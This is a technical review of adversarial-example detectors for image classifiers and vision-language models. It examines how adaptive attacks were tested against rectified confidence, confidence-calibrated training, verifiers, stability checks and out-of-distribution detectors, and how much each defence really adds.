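With ξ = 0.5, for example, the multiplier must be within 0.25 of its ideal value and confidence must exceed 2/3. For a right answer, the ideal multiplier is 1, so the actual one is at least 0.75 and rectified confidence is more than 2/3 × 0.75 = 0.5. For a wrong answer with confidence p, true confidence is at most 1 − p and the multiplier's error adds at most 0.25p, so rectified confidence is at most 1 − 0.75p, which is below 0.5 when p is above 2/3.

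### What the theorem leaves open to an attacker

Pang and colleagues write that this property prevents an attacker from fooling the label and the score at the same time. This works only if the multiplier is accurate at the input the attacker chooses, and the attacker can search for inputs where the multiplier is inaccurate.

If a classifier gives a wrong answer with confidence 0.9 and puts the remaining 0.1 on the true class, the ideal multiplier is 0.1/0.9, or 0.111. That multiplier would give a rectified confidence of 0.1, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 would reject the picture. To get it accepted, the attacker has to push the multiplier above 0.5/0.9, or 0.556.

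At that point the multiplier is off by 0.444, so ξ is 0.889, and the theorem requires a confidence above 1/(2 − 0.889) = 0.9. The picture's confidence is exactly 0.9, so the theorem stops applying just where the attack begins to succeed. The attack is therefore consistent with the theorem, which does nothing to prevent it. Experiments are needed to show whether an attacker can raise a small network's output from 0.111 to 0.556 without correcting the classifier's mistake.

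Pang and colleagues point out that any multiplier that does better than a constant guess of 0.5 satisfies the error condition for some ξ below 1. But under attack, a multiplier can be much less accurate than that guess. If the attacker in this example raised the multiplier to 0.9, its error would be 0.789, which is more than any allowed value of ξ permits.

Nobody can check the error while the system is running, because the ideal multiplier depends on the correct label. Pang and colleagues reply that the guarantee still works across a population. If the system rejects everything with confidence below γ, the theorem covers every remaining input with ξ below 2 − 1/γ, even though nobody knows which inputs those are. They estimate that the guarantee covers about half of adversarial points. That estimate comes from ten-step PGD attacks on the classifier alone, and an attack on the multiplier would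 presumably lower it. They also argue that an accurate multiplier may be easier to learn than a robust classifier.

### How rectified confidence did in its authors' tests

The main experiments use rectified confidence alone, without the confidence threshold that the theorem needs, partly because it is hard to control how many correct answers a system with two thresholds rejects. The experiments therefore test the score but provide little evidence about the theorem's guarantee.

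Rectified confidence did slightly better than plain confidence on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Under 100 steps of PGD at 8/255 with ten restarts, 58.21% of the accepted answers were right with rectified confidence and 57.30% with plain confidence, and the AUROCs were 0.776 and 0.768. At 16/255, the accuracies were 35.32% and 34.77%. True confidence had gained about 31 points over plain confidence, while rectified confidence, its learned substitute, gained about one.

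Older statistical detectors did worse than plain confidence here. Kernel density reached 53.12%, with an AUROC of 0.588. Pang and colleagues think this is because adversarial training makes a network's features irregular, so they don't fit the detectors' statistical assumptions.

The small gain may not come from the multiplier. Pang and colleagues tested the two factors separately under ten-step PGD. The multiplier alone gave 56.97%, confidence trained with the same kind of extra loss gave 57.42%, and the product gave 58.39%. Another entry, which appears to be the jointly trained network rejecting by plain confidence, reached 58.49%. If that reading is right, the extra loss slightly improved the classifier's own confidence, and the multiplier added nothing after training.

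All of these attacks ignored the detector. For an adaptive test, Pang and colleagues designed five objectives and ran each for 500 steps with ten restarts, using several weights:

- the classifier's cross-entropy plus the logarithm of rectified confidence
- the cross-entropy plus the multiplier's training loss
- confidence plus the logarithm of rectified confidence
- confidence plus the multiplier's training loss
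- the fourth objective again, with each wrong class as a target in turn.

Rectified confidence outperformed plain confidence against all five attacks. Plain confidence did worst against the multi-targeted attack, at 52.19%, compared with 56.73% under the first objective.

All these objectives are weighted sums, with the weaknesses described earlier. The multiplier's training loss is an especially doubtful target because it rises when rectified confidence moves away from true confidence in either direction. If the classifier still labels a picture correctly, an attack can raise this loss by making the system reject the correct answer, which doesn't help an attacker who wants a wrong answer accepted.

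A further test searched for the smallest change that fools the classifier and also lifts the detector's score above its median on the training pictures. Against rectified confidence, the attack needed an L∞ change of 38.58/255, compared with 14.99/255 to fool the classifier alone. Against two other rejectors trained with robust classifiers, it needed 30.48/255 and 37.54/255. These distances overstate the protection, because a detector with its threshold at the median would reject about half of all ordinary pictures, and a normal threshold is much easier for an attacker to pass. The comparison also leaves out plain confidence.

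The highest accuracy that Pang and colleagues report for rectified confidence under attack is 84.32%, against AutoAttack. This isn't an adaptive result, because AutoAttack targets only the classifier. It also isn't comparable with the 58.21%, because AutoAttack's code returns the altered picture only when the attack succeeds, and otherwise returns the original. The attack failed on 48.62% of the pictures, so the detector only had to tell unaltered pictures that the classifier got right from altered pictures that it got wrong. Under PGD, the pictures that the classifier gets right have been altered too, which makes the two groups much harder to tell apart.

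Pang and colleagues also checked that the network's gradients were not misleading. Accuracy fell from 54.40% to 0.95% as the attack budget rose from 8/255 to 128/255, as it should if the gradients are reliable. They measured accuracy before rejection, so the check covers the classifier but not the multiplier.

### A simpler attack on rectified confidence

The best outside evidence comes from a group with a rival design. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, attacked rectified confidence by maximising one product for each wrong class j:

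A(x') × p_j(x')

If this product is above one half, so is p_j, and the classifier therefore predicts j. The product is then the rectified confidence, so a detector with a threshold of one half accepts the wrong answer. The attacker has no weight to tune, and a high enough value always means the attack has succeeded.

Chen and colleagues ran this attack for 200 steps from several starting points and with three step sizes, and also ran AutoAttack. They counted a picture as broken if any attempt worked. They measured robust accuracy with detection, which is stricter than accuracy on accepted pictures. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, rectified confidence scored 48.8%, plain confidence 50.0%, and an adversarially trained network with no rejection 47.6%. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the figures were 44.8%, 46.1% and 45.1%.

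Rectified confidence did not beat plain confidence on either data set. It may not be any worse, since a gap of about one point on 1,000 pictures, with one training run per method, could easily be chance. Chen and colleagues had a reason to make their own detector look good, but that is less of a concern here because both of these methods were its competitors.

### Training the classifier to be unsure

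Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to give the correct class high confidence everywhere within the attack budget. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) instead taught the network to become less certain as a picture moves away from the original, so that a plain confidence threshold would reject attacked pictures.

For a change δ, the training target is a mixture of the correct label, with weight λ, and equal probabilities for all classes, with weight 1 − λ, where

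λ = (1 − ‖δ‖∞/ε)^10

within the budget, and zero beyond it. With ten classes, the target gives the correct class a probability of 1 for a clean picture, 0.41 for a change that uses a tenth of the budget, and 0.15 for one that uses a quarter. At the full budget, every class gets 0.1. Half of each training batch is clean. The attack on the other half maximises the highest probability among the wrong classes, so the network trains against an attacker who is trying to beat its confidence score.

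Stutz and colleagues hoped that the network's low confidence on attacked pictures would extend to larger budgets than the one used in training, and to other norms. Their test was thorough for its time, using seven attacks with up to 50 restarts and keeping the most confident wrong answer found for each picture. They set the threshold to reject only 1% of correctly classified clean pictures. On SVHN, 39.1% of accepted answers were wrong in the worst case, compared with 56.0% for adversarial training on the same mix of clean and attacked pictures. On CIFAR-10 the new method was slightly worse, at 68.4% against 62.7%. But with an L2 budget of 2, which neither network had trained against, its error on CIFAR-10 was 52.2%, compared with 98.4% for adversarial training.

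On SVHN, the best single attack on Stutz and colleagues' network produced an error of 23.6%, and combining all the attacks and restarts raised it to 39.1%. For adversarial training, the corresponding errors were 52.1% and 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues took the larger gap as evidence that their network was harder to attack. But if each new restart keeps finding images that the others missed, the search has probably not gone far enough, and the true error is higher.

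Later tests support the less favourable interpretation. When Pang and colleagues ran PGD against the method, 51.68% of accepted answers were correct. An attack that tried each wrong class in turn reduced this to 34.21%. The same change of attack lowered the figure for rectified confidence by only about two points, from 58.21% to 56.18%.

Chen and colleagues retrained the network with the original training procedure and compared the original PGD attack with their own. Their attack raises the log-probability of one wrong class at a time and tries several step sizes. The table shows robust accuracy with detection.

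| Data set | Budget | Original attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 88.5% | 83.2% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 85.3% | 75.5% |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 64.1% | 45.3% |
| SVHN | 16/255 | 62.3% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.7% | 27.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 38.2% | 8.8% |

The larger budget in each pair exceeds the training budget. On the two sets of colour photographs, the apparent resistance to larger changes almost disappeared. The training method may explain why the first attack missed so much. Stutz and colleagues describe the network's predictions as almost flat near the edge of the budget, and flat predictions give a gradient attack little gradient to follow.

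Their claim did hold on MNIST, where the network kept 75.5% at a budget of 0.4 while an adversarially trained network with a confidence threshold fell to zero. Chen and colleagues used only L∞ attacks, so they did not retest the claims about other norms.

### Counting the cost of rejection

For 99.3% of the MNIST test digits, Chen and colleagues found a change of at most 0.02 that made the confidence-calibrated network reject the picture. The MNIST result does not reflect this weakness, because robust accuracy with detection counts rejecting any altered picture as a success. Such rejections could be a serious problem for a car that has to call for human help whenever it rejects a speed-limit sign.

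Chen and colleagues propose stratified rejection, in which the penalty for rejecting a picture depends on how much the attacker has changed it. In the simplest version, rejecting a picture counts as an error if the change is no larger than a fraction α of the attacker's budget, and carries no penalty if the change is larger. This measure equals robust accuracy with detection when α = 0 and ordinary robust accuracy when α = 1, since rejection then never helps. In a smoother version, the penalty declines gradually as the change grows.

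Even a small α greatly increases the error of some methods. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, moving α from 0 to 0.05 raises the error of the confidence-calibrated network from 16.8% to 92.6%, but raises that of an adversarially trained network with a plain confidence threshold only from 8.4% to 8.5%.

Their own detector checks whether the classifier's answer is stable. For each input, it runs PGD within a small radius r to search for a nearby picture that the classifier labels differently, and rejects the input if it finds one. On CIFAR-10, it uses ten steps and a radius of 0.0055 (about 1.4/255), with the radius chosen so that the system rejects about 5% of correctly classified clean pictures. The check makes every prediction much slower, since each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network.

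A check whose search never misses would reduce an attacker's budget from 8/255 to about 6.6/255. Suppose an attacker has found a picture at the edge of the budget, a distance ε from the original, whose wrong answer the check accepts. Every picture within r of that picture must get the same wrong answer, or the check would have rejected the attack. One of them lies on the straight line back to the original, at a distance of ε − r, so the classifier must already be wrong there. This reduction helps if the classifier is robust at 6.6/255, but does almost nothing for a standard network, which fails at much smaller budgets.

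The detector's ten-step search can fail to find a nearby change of label, so an attacker may look for pictures on which it fails. Chen and colleagues tried this by looking for a picture that gets a high probability for the same wrong class both before and after the search alters it. The search has no usable gradient, so they applied BPDA with the identity function as the substitute.

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy with detection was 60.7% under AutoAttack, 57.4% under the adaptive attack, and 56.7% under all the attacks together. These are the designers' own attacks, and a better substitute than the identity might lower the figure further.

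An attacker can also trigger the check easily. With the full MNIST budget, the attacker could force a rejection or a mistake on all but 0.4% of digits for one version of the system. Against the same classifier without the check, the attacker failed on 89.3% of digits.

### How much the second score adds

Chen and colleagues tested the same kinds of classifier with and without rejection, so their results show roughly how much the classifier contributes and how much the score does. TRADES, in the table below, is a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean pictures against stable predictions under attack.

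| System on CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy with detection, 8/255 | Robust accuracy with detection, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no rejection | 47.6% | 10.8% |
| Adversarial training with plain confidence | 50.0% | 10.5% |
| Adversarial training with rectified confidence | 48.8% | 11.3% |
| Adversarial training with the stability check | 56.7% | 17.1% |
| TRADES, no rejection | 48.7% | 15.2% |
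| TRADES with plain confidence | 50.0% | 15.1% |
| TRADES with the stability check | 57.1% | 21.9% |
| Confidence-calibrated training | 27.7% | 8.8% |

At an attack budget of 8/255, the classifier accounts for more than four-fifths of the best totals. Plain confidence adds one or two points, and the stability check adds eight or nine. Confidence-calibrated training, which relies on rejection instead of teaching the network to label attacked pictures correctly, does worst. When the budget doubles and the classifiers mostly fail, the stability check still adds six or seven points, but the other scores add almost nothing.

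However, making a classifier more robust can make its confidence score less useful. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, compared many forms of adversarial training under the same conditions. Several raised accuracy under attack but made the network worse at giving its wrong answers higher uncertainty than its right ones. Someone who chose a classifier by robust accuracy alone could therefore get more confident mistakes.

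The proposed remedy is to train the network to withstand attacks on both the classifier and the detector. The network produces an amount of evidence for each class. Adding 1 to each amount and dividing by the new total gives the class probabilities. With three classes, evidence of (8, 1, 0) gives probabilities of 0.75, 0.17 and 0.08, while evidence of (0.8, 0.1, 0) gives 0.46, 0.28 and 0.26. The system rejects inputs whose probabilities are too evenly spread. During training, the attacker tries to distort the evidence as much as possible, and the network learns to keep it steady.

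This method improved on earlier ones in both accuracy and uncertainty ranking. However, the main comparison uses AutoAttack, which is designed to change the predicted class but not to make the wrong answer look certain, so it is weak evidence of how the method performs against an attacker who attempts both.

*Learning to Verify* trains only the second score to be robust. The classifier is a fixed, standard network with about 93% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures. A second network, the verifier, starts as a copy of the classifier and trains on pictures that fool both the classifier and the current verifier. The score is the probability that the verifier gives to the classifier's answer. The verifier is in effect an adversarially trained classifier, used only to check a more accurate one, and its own clean accuracy is 85.7%. In the ablation tests, most of the benefit came from this adversarial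 training.

The verifier rejected about 5.5% of clean pictures and missed 57.2% of the adaptive PGD attacks at 8/255 that fooled the classifier. Two other L∞ attacks gave almost the same figure. The AUROC was 0.79. Each attack had one assigned target class, so an attacker who tried all nine wrong classes and kept the best result would probably succeed more often.

An L2 attack with a radius of 3 got past the verifier 95.6% of the time on CIFAR-10. Part of that increase must come from the larger allowed change, since changing every colour value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives an L2 size of only about 1.7. The attack got past the verifier 37.6% of the time on STL-10, whose pictures have nine times as many pixels, so the same radius allows a much smaller change per pixel.

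## Authors' tests of detectors added to an existing classifier

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation and can lower accuracy on clean images. A detector added to an existing classifier avoids both problems, but it has to catch nearly every attack on its own.

Several groups proposed detectors of this kind in 2025 and 2026 and then attacked their own designs. Such a test can prove a detector weak, but an attack may fail because of its own poor loss, weights or search rather than the detector's strength.

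### A score based on six mild changes

In October 2026, Kalita and Singh attacked a stability score called decision consistency. It measures how stable a prediction is across six altered copies of the image: one rotated by two degrees, one with 10% more brightness, one with 10% more contrast, one with faint noise, one slightly blurred and one JPEG-compressed. The score is the average of the share of copies that keep the original label and one minus the average change in confidence. If five copies keep the label and confidence changes by 0.04 on average, the score is (0.833 + 0.96)/2, or about 0.90.

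Against PGD aimed only at the classifier, the score had an AUROC of 0.83 at a budget of 2/255, 0.80 at 4/255 and 0.73 at 8/255. The score works because smoothing partly undoes an attack, so the label of an attacked picture is more likely to change than that of a clean one.

For the adaptive test, Kalita and Singh ran 20 steps of PGD on four CIFAR-10 networks. The attack maximised

cross-entropy of the true class − λ × instability,

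where instability measures how far the six copies depart from the label and confidence that the classifier currently gives the attacked picture. They handled JPEG compression with BPDA.

| Weight λ | Predictions changed, 4/255 | AUROC, 4/255 | Predictions changed, 8/255 | AUROC, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 0.81 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.67 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 6% | 0.09 | 9% | 0.05 |

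The very low AUROC at λ = 5 overstates the damage, because few of those attacks changed the prediction.

The results for λ = 1 are more worrying for a defender. A detector with an AUROC of 0.67 that rejects 5% of ordinary pictures can catch at most 0.67/0.95, or about 71%, of attacked ones. At 8/255 the attack changed 86% of predictions, so at least 15% of the attacked pictures must have both fooled the classifier and passed the detector. The real share is probably much higher, because the detector could catch 71% at that threshold only if it caught no more at any looser one.

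### Why evasion and misclassification can conflict

The attacker has to fool the classifier and evade the detector within the same perturbation budget. An image just past the decision boundary gets the wrong label, but a slight blur may move it back across. To make the wrong label stable, the attacker has to push the image further past the boundary, which uses more of the budget. This may be why the attack with λ = 1 changed more predictions at 8/255 than at 4/255, while the AUROC stayed the same.

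Part of the conflict probably comes from Kalita and Singh's choice of loss. The instability term favours keeping whatever label the classifier currently gives, which is usually the correct one at the start of the attack. The six copies are only mildly changed, so their cross-entropy is about the same as the picture's own, ℓ. Without the small confidence term, the objective with λ = 5 is roughly ℓ − 5ℓ = −4ℓ, and maximising it makes the classifier more certain of the right answer. With λ = 1 the two terms nearly cancel. They start to favour the same changes only once the picture has crossed the classifier's decision boundary.

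An attacker could avoid this by choosing a wrong class and raising its probability for the picture and all six copies at once, which would make the two goals compatible from the first step. Kalita and Singh did not test stronger objectives and do not claim robustness.

They do report that the score still ranked correct answers above wrong ones on attacked pictures, with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.87 at every weight. At λ = 5, though, the AUROC compares a few wrong answers with many right ones that the attack had made unusually stable. A threshold set on ordinary pictures might still accept the wrong answers.

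### Inconsistency between layers

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, start from the idea that an attack leaves most of a network's layers fairly undisturbed and causes a sudden jump at one or a few of them. Their detector combines two scores, and it needs only clean pictures for training:

- Recovery testing uses small networks to reconstruct the activations of inner layers from those of the last one. The score is high when the errors are large and concentrated in a few layers.
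- Logit-layer testing applies a few learned, mild transformations to the picture. The score is high when the output moves a lot compared with the inner features.

The detector converts each score into a number that measures how unusual it would be for a clean picture, then adds the squares of the two numbers. Squaring penalises unusually low scores as well as high ones, so an attacker has to make both scores look typical.

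The detector caught 99.3% of ordinary PGD attacks on a CIFAR-10 network with perturbations of up to 8/255, while rejecting 5% of clean pictures. For adaptive attacks, Yun and colleagues counted how many of the pictures that the classifier got right before the attack ended up with a wrong answer that the detector accepted. This measures the attacker's success, but it is more lenient than robust accuracy with detection, because a system that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

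Their strongest attack used a weighted sum of the classifier's loss and the combined detector score, and ran for 50 steps with perturbations of up to 8/255. With the detector's false positive rate at 5%, the attack caused a wrong answer that the detector accepted on 77% to 79% of the pictures, depending on the weight. Orthogonal descent, which needs no weight, succeeded on 66%.

Even 79% is probably too low. Yun and colleagues tried weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and the attack did best with a weight of 1 at every false positive rate they tested, so a larger weight might have done better. They also averaged five runs instead of keeping the best result for each picture. With a weight of 1, the standard deviation across runs was eight percentage points.

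They also measured how much the attacker's goals conflict. For 1,000 pictures that ordinary PGD had already pushed into a wrong class, they compared the direction that further misleads the classifier with the direction that lowers the recovery score. The median cosine was −0.76, where −1 means exactly opposite, and the directions conflicted on 99.8% of the pictures.

On clean pictures the median cosine was only −0.03. The strong conflict therefore appears after PGD has finished, and an attacker who accounts for the detector from the start may never reach the region where it occurs. Even at −0.76, removing the conflicting part of a gradient leaves √(1 − 0.76²), or about 65%, of its length, which slows an attack but doesn't block it.

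To check for misleading gradients, they ran SimBA, an attack that uses only the classifier's outputs. It fooled the undefended classifier on 94% of pictures, but with the detector in place, only 2% were both misclassified and accepted. SimBA didn't use the detector's score, so this result doesn't show whether a gradient-free search that used it could evade the detector.

The detector looked far stronger when Yun and colleagues paired it with an adversarially trained classifier. The weighted attack then got a wrong answer past the detector for 6% to 7% of the pictures, at a 5% false positive rate. The share was 17% to 25% in a separate comparison of three adversarially trained classifiers, for which they give no false positive rate.

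The attack behind the 6% to 7% may have used too much of its budget to evade the detector and too little to fool the classifier. With a weight of 1, raising the false positive rate from 5% to 20% stopped almost none of the remaining wrong answers, so their detector scores must have been well inside the normal range.

### Distances in vision-language models

In *GeoDetect*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied older distance scores to vision-language models, which turn pictures and captions into points (embeddings) in a shared space where a picture should lie near the captions that fit it. They argue that an attack pushes a picture's embedding away from the region where ordinary pictures lie.

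One version of the detector measures the average distance from an input to its ten nearest neighbours in a random batch of clean pictures. Another estimates local intrinsic dimensionality, which depends on how the distances to the neighbours are spread out. The nearest-neighbour version had an AUROC above 0.99 against ordinary attacks on picture search with the CLIP model.

In the adaptive test, the attack subtracted 0.1 times the detector's score from its main objective. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues call this a white-box attack, but they computed the score with a different batch of clean pictures than the detector used, to avoid gradients that fit the quirks of a single batch. Averaging over many batches would also avoid such gradients and might give a stronger attack.

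On Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs, the AUROC of the nearest-neighbour version fell to between 0.60 and 0.68 for CLIP. For ALBEF and TCL, two models that also merge the picture and text embeddings, it fell to about 0.5, the level of random guessing. On another collection, COCO, it was 0.68 to 0.74. The paper nevertheless describes GeoDetect as robust in this test.

The dimensionality version did better in most cases, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.95, but its AUROC fell to 0.32 against one attack on a version of CLIP. Some of its good results are also suspect. For example, adapting the attack on ALBEF's merged embedding on Flickr30k raised the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.90.

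An attacker who knows about a detector can still use the ordinary attack, so adapting should never make detection easier. The adaptive attack must have been poor in this case, although the smaller reference batches in the adaptive test may explain part of the rise. The 0.74 is a better guide to how well the detector would do.

When ordinary attacks targeted TCL's merged embedding, the nearest-neighbour version had an AUROC of only 0.33 on Flickr30k. The attacked pictures tended to lie closer to clean pictures than other clean pictures did, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

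### Detecting attacks in batches

A detector that examines many inputs together can pick up differences too small to detect in a single input. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a batch of inputs differs from a set of clean ones, with a false alarm rate of 5%. Earlier batch tests, such as the SAMMD test described above, mostly compare averages. USAD compares how widely the features spread across each batch and how much each input's features vary under added noise.

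On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation size of 4/255, USAD flagged every batch of ten pictures altered by ordinary PGD, while SAMMD flagged 29%. Zhou and colleagues then used PGD to raise the classifier's loss while lowering the test statistic. They attacked each part separately and then the combination.

| Statistic | Batches of 10 flagged, ordinary PGD | Batches of 10 flagged, adaptive PGD | Batches of 50 flagged, adaptive PGD |
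|---|---|---|---|
| Feature spread | 100% | 19% | 61% |
| Variation under noise | 49% | 39% | 91% |
| Both combined | 100% | 82% | 100% |

The combined statistic held up far better than either of its parts. Evading both parts at once may be hard, but the attack on the combined statistic may also have been weaker, since one part can dominate the gradient. Attacking the two parts in turn, as selective gradient descent does, would help distinguish these explanations.

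Larger batches help the defender because small differences add up, but an attacker can dilute a batch with clean pictures. When 40 of 50 pictures were clean, USAD flagged only 35% of batches, even though the other ten were made with ordinary PGD.

### Comparing the tests

The table includes the verifier from *Learning to Verify*, which also leaves the classifier unchanged. All results are for adaptive attacks under the L∞ norm.

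| Detector | What the attack optimised | Budget | Detection | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision consistency | Loss on the true class, minus 1 or 5 times instability | 8/255 | AUROC 0.67 or 0.05 | 86% or 9% of predictions changed |
| Layer inconsistency | Classifier's loss and detector's score, three weights | 8/255 | Threshold set for 5% false positives | Accepted wrong answer for 77–79% of pictures |
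| Verifier, CIFAR-10 | A chosen wrong class and the verifier's score | 8/255 | AUROC 0.79; 43% of successful attacks caught | At least 96% reached the chosen class |
| GeoDetect, nearest neighbours | The ordinary attack's loss on the embeddings, minus 0.1 times the detector's distance score | 8/255 | AUROC 0.50–0.74 | Main results give AUROC alone |
| USAD, batches of ten | Classifier's loss and the batch statistic | 4/255 | 82% of batches flagged | Main results give detection alone |

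The results for layer inconsistency and the verifier are the easiest to interpret, because both tests count attacks that fool the classifier and also get past the detector. The decision-consistency test reports the two outcomes separately, so readers can at least see when attackers lowered detection by giving up most of the wrong answers. Readers can't see this from an AUROC or a detection rate alone.

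The verifier did best among the detectors in the table that judge single inputs, though more than half of the successful attacks still got past it. It is also the only one of these detectors that was trained on attacks against itself.

### Training the detector on attacks against it

Adversarial training can make a detector harder to attack successfully, just as it can a classifier. Training only the detector leaves the classifier's predictions on clean images unchanged, although the detector will reject some of those images.

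In one CIFAR-10 comparison, the adversarially trained verifier in *Learning to Verify* had an AUROC of 0.82 and missed 54% of successful adaptive attacks. Without adversarial training, the verifier had an AUROC of 0.01 and missed 99.8%. The paper also tested direct attacks on four existing types of score, including confidence and a simplified Mahalanobis distance. On CIFAR-10, each type missed at least 98% of successful attacks.

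Hosseini and colleagues' repeatedly retrained detector did much worse, probably because it saw only the logits, whereas the verifier sees the picture itself.

Making the training attacks more elaborate did not make the verifier more resistant to attack. The designers identified an activation signature for each class, a set of up to 256 activations that best separate real members of the class from attacks aimed at it. They then built the training attacks to match the signature of the target class as well as fool the classifier and the verifier. A verifier trained without signatures missed 51% of successful attacks, compared with 57% for one trained with them, though it was less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 pictures. Matching the signature may have left the training attacks with less budget for fooling the verifier, which would have made them less useful for training it.

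The verifier's robustness carried over to new methods of searching for an attack, but not always to new kinds of change to the input. It was trained only against seven-step PGD under the L∞ norm. Two other search methods with the same norm and budget got past it about as often as PGD did on all three data sets.

The L2 attack described earlier got past the verifier far more often than PGD did on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but less often on STL-10. At a threshold that rejects 5% of ordinary pictures, the verifier caught 2.7% of these attacks on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on SVHN. The AUROCs were 0.65 and 0.72, so the attacked pictures generally looked more suspicious than ordinary ones, but few looked suspicious enough to reject. The L2 attack could also make larger changes than PGD on such small pictures, so the new norm is not the only reason it succeeded more often. The designers suggest training on several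 norms and attack types.

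## Attack experiments on out-of-distribution detectors

An OOD detector is easier to attack than the detectors in the last two sections. The classifier's answer to an outlier doesn't matter, so the attacker can use the whole perturbation budget to change the detector's score.

### Aiming PGD at the main scores

The simplest OOD score is the classifier's confidence, which researchers in this field call the maximum softmax probability. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* gives a PGD attack on it for each direction. To disguise an outlier, PGD minimises the entropy of the class probabilities,

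−(p_1 log p_1 + … + p_K log p_K),

which is zero when one class has all the probability. To get an ordinary picture rejected, PGD minimises

−(log p_1 + … + log p_K)/K,

which is lowest when every class has probability 1/K. Neither loss depends on which class comes out on top.

The energy score uses the logits before softmax turns them into probabilities. In the version where a high value means a familiar input, it is

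log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)).

The logits (2, 1, 0) from the first section's example give an energy score of log 11.11, or 2.41. Adding 10 to each logit leaves the confidence at 0.665 but raises the energy score to 12.41, so the energy score retains information that softmax discards. That doesn't make the energy score harder to attack. An attacker can use PGD to raise it and disguise an outlier, or to lower it and get an ordinary picture rejected. PGD raises the score mostly by raising the largest logit, which tends to raise confidence too.

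The Mahalanobis distance compares an input's activations h in some layer with the average activations μ_c of each class:

(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The covariance matrix Σ describes how much the activations normally vary and how they vary together. Suppose a layer has two unrelated activations with variances of 1 and 0.01. A deviation of 0.5 in the first activation adds 0.25 to the distance, while the same deviation in the second adds 25. The detector takes the distance to the nearest class in each layer and uses logistic regression to combine these distances into one probability that the input is ordinary. PGD raises that probability for an outlier and lowers it for an ordinary picture.

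ODIN, another common detector, changes the picture slightly to raise the classifier's confidence, then divides the logits by a large number, often 1,000, before applying softmax. The attack in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* omits both steps and targets the plain softmax output. It also omits the Mahalanobis detector's similar change to the picture. An attack that accounted for these steps might therefore do more damage to both detectors.

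### Disguising outliers

In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) attacked ODIN and the confidence-calibrated classifier. The latter is trained to assign equal probability to every class when it sees artificial outliers, which another network generates near the boundaries between classes.

The attack used 100 steps of PGD on outliers from five sources to make a CIFAR-10 classifier assign each one to a randomly chosen class. It didn't use either detector's score and didn't need to, because both detectors accept images that the classifier labels with high confidence. The table shows the share of altered outliers that each detector accepted when its threshold rejected 5% of ordinary images.

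| Source of outliers | ODIN, 8/255 | ODIN, 16/255 | Confidence-calibrated, 8/255 | Confidence-calibrated, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet photographs | 81.6% | 98.7% | 42.5% | 45.4% |
| ImageNet | 68.8% | 97.4% | 46.4% | 47.5% |
| MNIST digits | 72.6% | 99.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| VOC12 photographs | 74.4% | 97.4% | 47.1% | 47.2% |
| Random noise | 0% | 4.2% | 20.9% | 21.9% |

Before the attack, ODIN caught more than 78% of each kind of outlier. Its success against disguised noise depended on the classifier. When Sehwag and colleagues switched to another network, ODIN missed nearly all of it.

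There are signs that the attack search failed on the confidence-calibrated classifier, which may explain why it looks stronger. Doubling the attacker's budget barely changed the results, and even an attack with no limit succeeded well under 100% of the time. Sehwag and colleagues suspected that this network's gradients gave the attack little useful information.

Adversarial training on ordinary pictures protected much less against attacks that started from an outlier. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network assigned 22.9% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures to the attacker's chosen class, compared with 54.9% of attacked VOC12 photographs and 87.9% of attacked random-noise images. The network had learned to resist changes only to pictures like those in its training set.

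### Training on perturbed outliers

One remedy is to include attacked outliers in the training. Sehwag and colleagues added a "background" class to the classifier and trained it on 5,000 outliers as well as the CIFAR-10 pictures, attacking both during training. With ImageNet outliers, the attacker's success rate on other ImageNet pictures fell from 44.9% to 7.4%. Some of the protection carried over to new sources of outliers, as training on VOC12 photographs instead reduced the success rate on ImageNet pictures to 15.8%. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures fell by at most 1 percentage point with one source of outliers and 3.1 points with four.

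*Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* proposes a similar method, ALOE, that keeps the original classes. For ordinary pictures, ALOE is the same as adversarial training. For outliers, PGD searches for the change that moves the output furthest from equal probabilities, and the network learns to keep the probabilities equal despite that change. The outliers came from a collection of 80 million small web pictures.

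The next table gives AUROCs on CIFAR-10, averaged over six sets of outliers. The attacker altered both the ordinary pictures and the outliers. "Outlier exposure" trains on the same kind of outliers without attacking them.

| Detector | No attack | 1/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.916 | 0.103 | 0.001 |
| ODIN | 0.939 | 0.285 | 0.011 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.885 | 0.325 | 0.011 |
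| Outlier exposure | 0.985 | 0.251 | 0.015 |
| Adversarial training on ordinary pictures only | 0.872 | 0.667 | 0.480 |
| ALOE | 0.983 | 0.913 | 0.755 |

A change of one colour level out of 255 was enough to make the four standard detectors perform worse than guessing. Outlier exposure was the best of them on unaltered images, but training on unaltered outliers did not help it detect altered ones.

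ALOE had an AUROC of 0.913 at 1/255, but a threshold that let through 95% of the ordinary pictures in this test also let through 54% of the outliers, compared with 5.5% when neither group was attacked. ALOE did much worse on CIFAR-100, where its AUROC fell from 0.837 to 0.612 at the same tiny budget.

The same researchers followed ALOE with ATOM (2021), which selects the outliers it trains on from a larger pool. ATOM is meant to resist only attacks on outliers, so its threat model excludes attackers who want ordinary inputs rejected.

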